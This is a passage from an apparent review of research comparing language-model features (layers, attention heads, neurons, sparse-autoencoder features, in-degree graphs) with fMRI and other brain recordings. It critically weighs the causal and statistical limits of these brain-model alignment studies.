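Kumar and colleagues also asked whether the heads that encode grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, are the heads that best predict brain activity. This held in the angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, and in the middle frontal gyrus, but hardly in medial prefrontal cortex. The link disappeared when they shuffled features between heads and when they used an untrained BERT, so it isn't simply a product of the architecture. BERT predicted activity in Broca's area well, but the area showed no strong link to grammatical heads. The researchers suggest that the stories may not have contained enough complex grammar, and they caution that predicting brain activity well doesn't make the heads a model of how the cortex works.

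### Neurons with similar time courses

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, grouped neurons by when they are active. Here a neuron is one output dimension of an MLP, which gives 9,216 neurons in BERT and 131,072 in each of three Llama models from Meta. After aligning the activations with the brain images, the researchers approximated the whole table $X$ with 64 shared time courses:

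$$\min_{D,A} \; \lVert X - DA \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1 .$$

Each column of $D$ is one time course, and $A$ contains each neuron's coefficient for each time course. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of these coefficients at zero. A neuron belongs to the time course for which its coefficient is largest.

Sun and colleagues then used the same 64 time courses to reconstruct the fMRI signals of 59 people who heard a story called "Shapes", also from Narratives. This produced a map for each time course of the brain areas whose activity followed it, and software compared each map with 17 known brain networks. For example, one time course from Llama 3 was associated with higher activity in the language network and two salience networks, which respond to important events, and with lower activity in part of the visual cortex.

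The groups are easy to match with brain networks, but they lose a lot of information. The 64 time courses explained about 60% of the variance in BERT's neurons and 50% in those of the Llama models. Neurons with similar time courses also needn't influence one another. Two neurons might both become active during dialogue, one because it detects quotation marks and the other because it detects names.

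The brain evidence is also limited. The method reconstructs the fMRI signals instead of predicting held-out parts, so some of the fit may be noise. Testing across 59 listeners helps rule out noise that differs between people, but not accidental matches to the one story they all heard.

### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists often locate a person's language areas with a localizer, a short test that compares brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the units of 18 language models and selected the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words. These units predicted brain activity better than random units did. Switching them off also lowered the models' performance on language tasks more than switching off the same number of other units.

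Unlike the layer and head comparisons, this experiment provides evidence that the group affects what the model does. A related study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), applies the approach only to grammatical agreement. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) goes further by measuring how removing parts of a model changes its fit to brain recordings.

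However, the causal evidence is weaker than it looks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that setting a unit to zero can cause damage that has little to do with its role. For example, zeroing a unit whose value is normally near 50 may disrupt the model whatever the unit represents. The critics argue that finding and switching off such outliers could explain the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues, in which case the selected units needn't form a language network.

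Better controls could settle much of this. Researchers could replace a unit's activation with its average, which would be less disruptive than setting it to zero. They could also choose comparison units more carefully. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), for example, compares the selected units with both random units and the least active ones, in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

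Even a perfect ablation would show only that the model depends on a group of units, not which earlier features those units combine, which is the question He and Toyoizumi address.

### SAE features and the location of meanings

In the studies above, the groups consist of units that may mix several concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate the concepts first. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL (16,384 features per layer) and Llama-3.1-8B (32,768 features per layer). They then used GPT-4 to label each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other.

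Two students checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the labels overall and changed the label of 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. Moving those features out of the semantic group made little difference to the results.

The brain data came from eight people who listened to 27 stories, with about six hours of fMRI per person. Guo and colleagues tested each regression on whole stories left out of the training data, which avoids the problem with random splits. They got the following prediction accuracies at layer 24 of GPT-2 XL.

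| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 |
| Semantic | 0.285 |
| Random, with the same total variance as the semantic features | 0.213 |
| Random, with the same number of features | 0.198 |
| Syntactic | 0.127 |
| Related to prediction | 0.087 |
| Lexical | 0.019 |

Semantic features alone reached 94% of the full accuracy, but random features reached 65%, so many features carry some information about the same brain signals. A fairer estimate of the semantic features' importance is the share of the explained variance that only semantic features explained, which was 52%. Another 28% was shared between categories.

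The labels also help explain why middle layers fit brain recordings best. The share of lexical features was highest (55%) at the input. Semantic features peaked at 41% in layer 24, and features related to prediction peaked at 37% in layer 44. The peak in layer 44 is consistent with the guess that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token.

Guo and colleagues' main experiment examined which brain regions each kind of meaning fits best. They divided the semantic features into five groups, covering concrete things, events, emotions, social life and places. They used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which of five language regions would match each group, giving 10 expected matches among the 25 combinations. For example, they expected emotion features to fit the anterior temporal lobe and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex best.

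The observed accuracies correlated at 0.72 with these expectations. This is a strong result because the expectations only divide the combinations into 10 matches and 15 others, so the correlation could reach only about 0.85 even if every expected match scored higher than every other combination. Ratings of individual words for properties such as concreteness and emotion gave a correlation of only 0.31. The SAE features may do better partly because they reflect context, while a word's rating is the same in every sentence.

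Some of the reported numbers don't agree. Guo and colleagues write that 7 of the 25 combinations were significant and that 6 of those were expected, which gives a p-value of 0.007. But elsewhere they describe eight combinations as significant, all of them expected. If the second count is right, the evidence is even stronger than they report, but a reader can't tell which count is correct.

The causal test contains another inconsistency. The researchers replaced the semantic features at layer 24 with their average values and report that $r^2$ fell by 0.14, but the full regression had an $r^2$ of only 0.092, and a squared correlation can't fall below zero. They may have used a different measure or reported a change in $r$. In a separate comparison, which is easier to interpret, accuracy fell from 0.304 to 0.194 when they removed the semantic features and refitted the regression.

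Removing features from a layer and predicting the brain from the same layer tests whether the regression depends on them. It doesn't show that they affect anything later in the language model. Guo and colleagues describe the result only as consistent with a causal role.

Only one of their analyses connects features in different layers. For each semantic feature in layer 24, they found the most similar feature in layer 20 and used a linear fit to predict one from the other. The unexplained part is a rough measure of what changed between the layers. Adding these unexplained parts to the semantic features raised accuracy from 0.285 to 0.303. The researchers interpret this as preliminary evidence that the brain responds to unexpected meaning, but the unexplained parts could also reflect ordinary processing in the four layers between. Each layer 24 feature is matched with only one layer 20 feature,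 so the analysis can't show how many earlier features contribute to it.

### SAE features for single sentences

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used far less text but measured each response more precisely. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner, which is stronger than the usual 3 tesla. The researchers averaged the three repetitions and kept only left-hemisphere voxels with reliable responses.

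The features came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The main SAE had about 32,000 features in five nested sets. Training forces the first set to reconstruct the activations roughly on its own, and each further set reduces the remaining error, so early features are general and later ones are more specific. The regression also included surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, averaged over the sentence.

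For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues selected a small number of features and then fitted a ridge regression with them. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted brain activity about as well as the model's full 2,304-dimensional activations. The selected features are specific enough to show what a voxel responds to.

An earlier study of the same recordings identified voxels that respond to difficult sentences and others that respond to abstract or concrete meanings. Surprisal alone explained responses in the voxels for difficult sentences as well as any set of features did, but explaining the other two kinds required features for content. Among 160 voxels for abstract meaning, a feature for scenes and places lowered the predicted response in 156, and a feature for emotions and relationships raised it in 144.

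The researchers then looked at voxels that respond reliably to language but fit neither pattern. Most remained hard to explain, but 32 of the 160 shared a set of 10 features, mainly about people, their actions and their relationships. When the researchers searched another 1,490 such voxels for the same pattern, they found it mostly near the left junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. In the five people with enough matching voxels, 80% of those voxels lay in an area that other studies associate with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of well-predicted voxels that didn't match. The search didn't use the voxels' locations, which makes the result more convincing, although three of the eight people didn't clearly show it.

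The findings for the core language network are harder to reconcile with a hierarchy of features. When Lepori and colleagues used the features that predicted one voxel to predict another, accuracy was 0.51 within the same language region and 0.50 between regions, so the regions seem to share most of their features. This doesn't directly contradict the in-degree map, because single sentences give little opportunity for integration over longer periods, and several areas where the high in-degree group did better, such as 7m, lie outside the core language network.

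Surprisal explained activity in frontal regions relatively well, while temporal regions needed more features for content. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. Surprisal changes quickly from word to word, so fast features may better fit an area that follows it. This may be one reason Broca's area fell on the low in-degree side of He and Toyoizumi's map. Adding surprisal to both of their regressions would test this.

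The regressions relied mostly on general features. They selected the first 128 features, only 0.4% of the total, far more often than chance would predict. This offers some support for using a small number of principal components, since the directions that describe a language model broadly also seem to matter most for the brain. However, each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so more specific features may be undetectable at this scale.

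Analyses that use interpretable features still need controls. One of the two most frequently selected features responds to the first token of a text, so its average activation over a sentence is higher when the sentence has fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this average mainly indicates whether they contain rare words that the model splits into pieces. The influence of token count would have been much harder to notice with principal components.

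*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to vision models and matched each voxel with the SAE feature whose responses to thousands of photographs were most similar to the voxel's. Across six models and eight people, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 and a maximum of 0.76. Features matched to brain areas for faces, places or words responded to images of those things. Choosing the best of many thousands of features inflates similarity, but with 9,000 photographs chance matches would reach only about 0.05. The method does not intervene on the vision models.

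### What readable groups leave out

Grouping features by in-degree can show that features with many links predict area PF better than features with few, but not what information PF receives. Labels on SAE features, such as "emotions" or "places", can describe that information, and neuroscientists can compare a head's look-back distance directly with a temporal receptive window. Readable groups are also easier to check than a list of 10 principal components, because anyone can read the sentences that activate a feature and dispute its label.

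None of these groupings measures how features in one layer influence features in another. Suppose a layer 12 feature for people predicts activity near the temporoparietal junction. The language model may have copied the feature almost unchanged from the word "she", or it may have combined a name, a verb and something from the previous sentence. The SAE label and the fit to the brain recordings would be the same in both cases, although only the second involves much integration. The layer number doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the residual stream can carry a simple feature through to the last layer.

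Lepori and colleagues' regressions used only 828 different features across the language network. Researchers could combine the two approaches by measuring the influence of lower-layer SAE features on these 828, calculating the effective number of sources for each, and testing whether higher areas rely on features with more sources. They would still need to control for speed, but could then name the features responsible for any difference.

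The table compares these groupings with He and Toyoizumi's.

| Study | Features and groups | Recordings | Main result | Test inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Toyoizumi | Principal components, by in-degree; OPT-125m | fMRI, 345 people, 27 stories | Difference map correlates at 0.54 with brain time constants | Noise in a lower layer |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Whole layers; GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 | Electrodes, 9 patients, one podcast | Deeper layers match later activity | None |
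| Raugel and colleagues | Whole layers; 22 models | MEG, 3 people, 10 hours each | Order becomes clearer with size and context | None; comparison with untrained models |
| Kumar and colleagues | 144 attention heads; BERT | fMRI, 63 people, 3 stories | Prefrontal and anterior temporal areas favour heads that look further back | None; shuffled heads and untrained model |
| Sun and colleagues | Neurons grouped by 64 time courses; BERT and Llama 1–3 | fMRI, 59 people, one story | Time courses match known brain networks | None |
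| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Units that respond to language; 18 models | Existing brain data | Selected units predict the brain better than random ones | Switching units off |
| Guo and colleagues | SAE features, by meaning; GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B | fMRI, 8 people, 27 stories | Kinds of meaning match expected regions, with a correlation of 0.72 | Replacing features with their averages, measured only by the fit to the brain |
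| Lepori and colleagues | SAE features selected for each voxel; Gemma-2-2b | fMRI, 8 people, 200 sentences | General features predict best, and language regions share most of them | None |
| Mao and colleagues | Single SAE features matched to voxels; 6 vision models | fMRI, 8 people, thousands of photographs | Features match areas for faces, places and words | None |

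## What the graphs can explain about networks and brains

Suppose the in-degree result survived every statistical control, so that features with many incoming links really did predict higher cortical areas better. He and Toyoizumi's interpretation would still combine three claims that need different evidence:

1. Certain features in layer 4 influence a given feature in layer 9. Adding noise to the language model tests this directly.
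2. A group of layer 9 features predicts activity in a brain area. This is a correlation, measured on held-out recordings.
3. The language model and the brain combine information in similar ways. No experiment in the study tests this. He and Toyoizumi infer it from the influence matrix and the brain predictions.

The inference can be wrong even if the matrix and the predictions are both accurate.

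### Different computations with the same result

Imagine two systems that follow how tense a story is by averaging over its sentences, with recent sentences counting more. Let $x_t$ be the tension of sentence $t$. An updating system remembers only its current average and revises it after each sentence:

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_t .$$

An archive system stores the tension of every sentence and calculates the average afresh each time:

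$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\, x_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_{t-2} + \dots$$

For tensions of 4, 0 and 8, the updating system's average goes from 2 to 1 to 4.5. The archive system computes 4 + 0 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the third sentence, and the two systems also produce the same results for any other story.

After 20 sentences, the updating system combines two numbers at each step, while the archive system combines 20. If a brain area worked like the updating system and a transformer like the archive system, a regression could still predict the area's activity perfectly from the transformer's feature, apart from measurement noise. More recordings of people listening to stories wouldn't reveal the difference. In-degree would miss it too, because He and Toyoizumi add up the influence over all lags, so the 20 stored values would count as one source.

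Researchers could tell the two systems apart by intervening inside them. Erasing the record of the first sentence would change the archive system's next average, but the updating system has no such record to erase. Researchers can intervene this way in a language model, but He and Toyoizumi's recordings contain no comparable intervention in a brain.

Real language models provide a similar case. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) measured how much each word of a text matters when features from five language models are used to predict brain activity. Three of the models are transformers, which look back at earlier words through attention, one is Mamba, which carries a running summary from word to word, and the fifth is a hybrid. All five relied on the text in much the same way, so a good fit to brain recordings gives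 little information about the mechanism that produced the features.

### What an encoding model shows about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions an encoding model allows. If a stimulus and a brain signal are statistically related, the stimulus may affect the signal, the signal may affect the stimulus, or a common cause may affect both. When the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, only the first of these explanations is possible.

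Weichwald and colleagues consider experimental conditions, such as an instruction to rest or to plan a movement. He and Toyoizumi's predictors are features that a language model computes from a story, so their causal diagram has another branch:

$$F \leftarrow S \rightarrow X .$$

The features $F$ and the brain signal $X$ are correlated because both depend on the story $S$, although neither affects the other. The high in-degree group's advantage in area PF therefore suggests that PF responds to some property of the story that this group represents better. The advantage doesn't show which property this is, or that PF computes it from many sources.

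Even this conclusion needs some care, because nobody randomised the stories. Most listeners heard the events in one fixed order, so time could be a common cause. For example, attention might decline during a story while some features vary with position in the story.

An encoding model also can't distinguish direct from indirect effects. Sound must reach PF through other areas, but an encoding model fitted to PF alone would look the same if sound reached it directly. Weichwald and colleagues show that adding a decoding model, which predicts the stimulus from brain activity, can help separate the two. If an area responds to the stimulus but doesn't improve the decoding when the model already uses all the other recorded areas, the stimulus affects it only indirectly, through those areas.

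They applied this rule to electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, in 18 men who alternately rested and planned reaching movements. Rhythms of 8 to 14 hertz over sensorimotor or occipital cortex seemed to be direct effects of the instruction to rest or plan. The precuneus and anterior cingulate cortex seemed to respond only because other areas had changed.

He and Toyoizumi could try the same with their recordings by decoding a high in-degree component from the whole cortex, with and without PF. If PF added nothing, this would fit a hierarchy in which PF receives the information through lower areas. If PF improved the decoding, the result would be harder to interpret, because the rule requires knowing the activity of the intermediate areas, and fMRI measures that activity with a lot of noise. PF could improve the decoding just by providing a second noisy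 copy of the same information.

### Integration or a broad set of useful features

The best argument for He and Toyoizumi's interpretation is that they grouped the components without brain data. They ranked the components by an experiment inside the language model, yet for both OPT-125m and GPT-2 the resulting difference map correlated with the brain's time constants. If the match between language models and brains were superficial, there would be no obvious reason for a count of links to sort cortical areas.

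But language itself could produce this pattern. Whether a word is a verb depends on a few words around it, while what a character wants may depend on several paragraphs, so any system must combine more information to represent the character's wishes. The model and the brain could therefore both have features that need many inputs, and these features could match even if the two systems compute them in completely different ways. The systems would still be similar in what they represent, but this is a weaker similarity than He and Toyoizumi propose.

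In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, Antonello and Huth (2024) make a related argument about some researchers' view that language models fit brain data because the brain, like the models, constantly predicts the next word. The main evidence for this view is that features that are better for predicting the next word also tend to be better for predicting brain activity. Antonello and Huth confirmed this with 97 sets of features and fMRI from five people who each heard about five hours of stories, finding a correlation of 0.847.

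Antonello and Huth then showed that other measures also correlate strongly with how well a set of features predicts brain activity. One is generality. For each set of features, they compressed static word vectors into the 20 numbers most useful for predicting that set, then tested how well those numbers predicted the other sets. Another is how well a set transfers to the internal features of an English-to-German translation system, but this correlation doesn't imply that listeners translate podcasts into German.

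The late layers of language models are best at predicting the next word, but they explained less brain activity than the middle layers in nearly every voxel. Antonello and Huth conclude that language models fit brain data because they capture many linguistic properties. Predicting words is one way to learn these properties, but other tasks would also work. They leave open whether the brain predicts words, but argue that this kind of evidence can't establish that it does.

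A later case supports their caution. Several studies had found that brain activity before a word begins already contains information about that word, which seemed to show prediction. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next*, Antonello (2026) describes how Schönmann and colleagues found the same effect in two systems that predict nothing. The words of a text depend on each other, so a system that represents only "once upon a" also carries information about "time". Earlier researchers' statistical corrections didn't solve the problem.

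The same reasoning applies to in-degree. A component with many sources may carry many kinds of information and so predict brain activity well. But generality alone can't explain the difference map, because the high in-degree group would then predict better everywhere, and the low in-degree group did better in A4, A5 and Broca's area. The feature-discovery account also requires different areas to respond to different linguistic properties, which is plausible. To test whether in-degree matters apart from generality, He and Toyoizumi could calculate each component's generality and compare groups that differ in in-degree but not in generality.

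Lepori and colleagues found that their regressions relied on general features. They regard this as evidence of a deeper correspondence between language models and the brain, because it rules out a match based on accidental details. But Antonello and Huth's account also predicts a reliance on general features, so the result doesn't favour shared computation over shared content.

### The cross-lingual challenge

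*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* tests the idea of shared computation more broadly. It uses fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 95 minutes. The researchers averaged the signals within each of 416 brain regions and predicted them with a multilingual BERT, a separate BERT for each language, and static word vectors.

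The brain regions that a layer predicted best hardly changed with depth, though they should have if successive layers corresponded to successive stages in the brain. BERT's contextual activations explained some brain activity that static vectors couldn't, but they didn't consistently outperform static vectors, so combining words in context is probably not the main reason for the fit between the network and the brain. The researchers conclude that the fit mostly reflects word meanings that survive from layer to layer.

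The stable maps don't directly contradict He and Toyoizumi, who compare features within one layer. The result for static vectors is a bigger problem, because it would leave little of the fit for integration to explain. That result conflicts with the large advantage Jain and colleagues report for contextual features, and with Kumar and colleagues' finding that BERT outperformed static vectors in several areas, including the angular gyrus. Averaging over large regions could hide local effects of context.

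### The global workspace study

He and Toyoizumi took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, so evidence for a workspace in language models might seem to support it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported such evidence in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens to find the concepts in a model's activations that are ready to be put into words, and called this set of representations the J-space.

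Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning, in contrast to automatic processing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

The J-space has little bearing on in-degree because the J-space concerns a feature's effects, while in-degree counts its sources. The name "Paris", copied unchanged from the text, could be easy for the model to report even with only one source. A component that combines 15 sources might affect only the grammar of the next word and never become reportable. Out-degree is a closer counterpart to the J-space, but He and Toyoizumi's prediction about out-degree already conflicts with the workspace theory.

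Middle layers also tend to fit brain recordings best, but many properties of language models peak there, so the shared location is weak evidence of a link. A more direct test would measure how much each of the 20 components in a layer overlaps with the J-space. If components with more sources overlapped more with it, and the overlap predicted which components fit higher cortical areas, the two lines of research would support each other.

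### Removing what predicts the brain

Several researchers have gone beyond correlation by removing information from a language model and measuring what else changes. In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2023) removed six linguistic properties from BERT's activations: sentence length, the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, its sequence of main phrases, its tense, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is singular or plural.

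For each property, they fitted a regression from the property to the activations and subtracted the part it predicted. If $W$ contains the activations and $T$ the labels for a property, the remaining activations are

$$r = W - T\hat{\theta} ,$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ contains the fitted weights. The removal worked well. At layer 6, a classifier's accuracy at telling whether the object was singular or plural fell from 94.5% to 54.2%, close to chance.

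Oota and colleagues then used the remaining activations to predict fMRI recordings from 18 people who listened to "The 21st Year". Removing any one property significantly lowered prediction accuracy at every layer, while removing random labels did not. The two grammatical properties were most closely related to the rise and fall of accuracy across layers. Accuracy remained substantial even after they removed all six properties.

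This helps identify the information a regression relies on. For example, if removing tense erased the high in-degree group's advantage in PF, that would link the advantage to tense. But the subtraction also removes anything correlated with the property. Oota and colleagues edited the activations after extracting them, so BERT itself ran as before. The experiment therefore shows which information the brain prediction uses, but doesn't test how BERT or the brain computes it. BERT also saw at most 20 previous words, so the results provide little evidence about integration over a whole story.

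In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva trained a language model to make its activations less useful for predicting fMRI. They attached a second output that learned to predict fMRI from the activations, and they reversed the training signal that this output sent back into the model. At the same time, ordinary training on text preserved the model's language modelling. As a control, they trained other models in the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order.

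The comparison included only models for which the training had worked, meaning that brain prediction had fallen significantly and language modelling had not. On more than 200 linguistic tests, BERT and Llama models that had lost brain information did worse than the controls. The evidence for GPT-2 was weaker. The difference narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings (p = 0.055), and results were mixed with the other set, where the training had removed less brain information.

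Merlin and Toneva interpret this as evidence that linguistic competence requires alignment with the brain. A more cautious reading fits the data equally well. If brain activity reflects word meanings and grammar, then changing a model's activations so that they no longer predict brain activity will also remove some information about meaning and grammar. The model will then do worse on tests of meaning and grammar, whether or not it processes them in the same way as the brain.

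Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, removed individual features from three models that process video, sound and text together. They trained SAEs on each model and selected about 100 units that best matched fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They then set these units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from removing an equal number of other units with similar activity.

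Removing the brain-matched units lowered the correlation with brain activity by 0.001 to 0.010 more than removing the control units. These differences are small compared with the correlations of 0.36 to 0.38 that the three models' brain predictions reached. Some drop was also to be expected, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen the units for their match with fMRI.

The effect on question answering is a more independent test, and the models differed on it. Qwen3-Omni fell from 61.3% to 51.7% on OmniBench, whose questions combine an image with an audio clip, and nearly all of this drop was beyond what the control produced. Averaged over five benchmarks, however, its excess drop was only 1.7 percentage points, and the other two models showed almost none. Features that predict brain activity can therefore matter for what a model does, but this isn't true in general.

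None of these experiments measures in-degree. Researchers could adapt Zhang and colleagues' design by removing high in-degree units from one copy of a model and low in-degree units from another, with the same total activity in each set. If integration matters, the first copy should do worse than the second on questions that depend on several parts of a story, and better on questions about single words.

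### Combining several kinds of evidence

Jia proposes reserving "alignment" for cases that pass four tests and calling everything else "correspondence". First, features must predict brain activity better than strict controls do. Second, their pattern of fit across brain areas must resemble the pattern found when one brain recording is compared with another. Third, removing a proposed mechanism from the features must worsen predictions specifically where that mechanism should matter. Fourth, the fit must come reasonably close to the reliability of the brain recordings.

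In He and Toyoizumi's study, the features predict brain activity and the difference map puts brain areas in a meaningful order, which is evidence relevant to two of these tests. The study lacks strict controls and doesn't test the effect of removing a mechanism. An analyst could test this by rerunning the language model with attention limited to the last few words. If long-range integration explains the high in-degree group's advantage, this limit should reduce the group's prediction accuracy in PF but leave it mostly unchanged in A4 and A5.

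Jia's requirements may be too strict for some recordings. In one dataset, comparisons between repeated recordings passed the second test in all nine versions. In another, comparisons between people who heard the same podcast failed overall. Since comparisons between human brains can fail on such data, a language model's failure is weak evidence that it works differently from a brain.

### Testing explanations with new stories

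Generative causal testing turns an encoding model into a statement that an experiment can refute (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*). According to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, researchers first find the short phrases for which the encoding model predicts the strongest response in a brain area. A language model summarises these phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation". Researchers then use a language model to write new stories with paragraphs that fit the summary, and people read the stories in the scanner. If the explanation is right, these paragraphs should activate the area more than ordinary text does.

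Three people returned to the scanner for this test, and the paragraphs reliably activated their target areas in all three. Explanations were more reliable where the encoding models were more stable. The method also separated three neighbouring areas that respond to places. Stories written for one area at first activated the others too, so the researchers wrote stories meant to activate only one. One of the areas, the retrosplenial cortex, responded more to names such as "Tokyo" than to general descriptions of locations. In prefrontal cortex, the researchers found small regions that respond to dialogue, clock times or measurements.

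The experimenters choose the text, so this is a causal test in Weichwald and colleagues' sense, and it shows that something about the paragraphs affects the area. A paragraph about cooking may also be more concrete than the baseline text, so the choice of comparison text matters. Three people are enough to show that the method can work, but not to show how consistently such regions appear in the population.

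A similar experiment could test the in-degree hypothesis. Researchers could write pairs of stories from the same sentences, with the later sentences depending on the earlier ones in only one version. If He and Toyoizumi are right, the difference between versions should be large in high in-degree components and in PF, and small in low in-degree components and in A4 and A5. This would be much stronger evidence than a correlation between existing maps. It still couldn't distinguish the updating system from the archive system, since both give the same result for every story.

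### In-degree graphs as interpretability tools

An in-degree graph is not very informative about the language model itself. Suppose component 7 of layer 9 has 14 incoming links. An analyst still doesn't know whether the component concerns dialogue, grammar or position in the text, which words activate it, or how the model's output would change without it. Attribution graphs provide much of this information for a single prompt.

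The graph could still be useful for choosing which features to study more closely, since the noise experiment takes little compute and covers a whole text. It would serve as an explanation only if its features had meanings, it accurately predicted the effects of new interventions, and its results held across layers and models.

To study meaning, an analyst could replace the principal components with labelled SAE units and check each label with newly written text. Generative causal testing uses the same idea, but the test is much easier with a language model, which can process thousands of new paragraphs without a scanner. The analyst could then change a unit and measure how the probability of each possible next word changes, to find the unit's effect on the output.

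To find out which words a feature depends on, the analyst could use the method that Proietti and colleagues apply to brain prediction. They give each word $i$ in the preceding text an importance $a_i$ and measure how widely the important words are spread:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i\, (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{\sum_i a_i}} .$$

Here $d_i$ is how many words back word $i$ lies, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance weighted by importance. If a feature depends equally on the current word and the one before it, the spread is 0.5. If it depends equally on the current word and one 20 words back, the spread is 10. In-degree could be the same in both cases, so the spread would add information about integration over time.

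A good graph should also predict what happens when someone changes the model in a new way. The thresholded graph can't do this because it contains only the presence or absence of links. Even the full influence matrix can't, because its absolute values hide whether an effect is positive or negative. But the noise experiment produces signed averages $\bar{J}_{ij}(\tau)$ for each lag before He and Toyoizumi combine them. If an analyst adds $\delta_{i,t}$ to lower-layer component $i$ at token $t$, these averages predict a change of

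$$\widehat{\Delta y}_{j,t} = \sum_i \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \bar{J}_{ij}(\tau)\, \delta_{i,\,t-\tau}$$

in higher-layer component $j$. The analyst could compare this prediction with the actual change on a new story, or after disturbing several components at once. The share of the change that the averages explain is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t (\Delta y_{j,t} - \widehat{\Delta y}_{j,t})^2}{\sum_t \Delta y_{j,t}^2} .$$

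For a feature that multiplies two inputs, each input's effect averages out, so the predicted change and the score would both be close to zero. A low score would therefore indicate that the graph does not represent how the feature works. Comparing the score with one from copying alone would show how much the matrix captures beyond what the residual stream carries forward.

He and Toyoizumi tested stability by comparing the order of brain areas between models, but two models could produce the same order from different features. A more specific test could build on the method of Zhang and colleagues, who paired brain-matched SAE units from different models by how similarly they responded to the same material. The average correlation within pairs was 0.51 to 0.53, at least 13 times the highest value after shifting one model's responses in time. An analyst could pair features from OPT-125m and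 OPT-350m in this way and check whether a feature with many sources in one model also has many in the other. The order of brain areas hardly agreed between these two models, and this test could show whether the features differ or only their relation to the brain.
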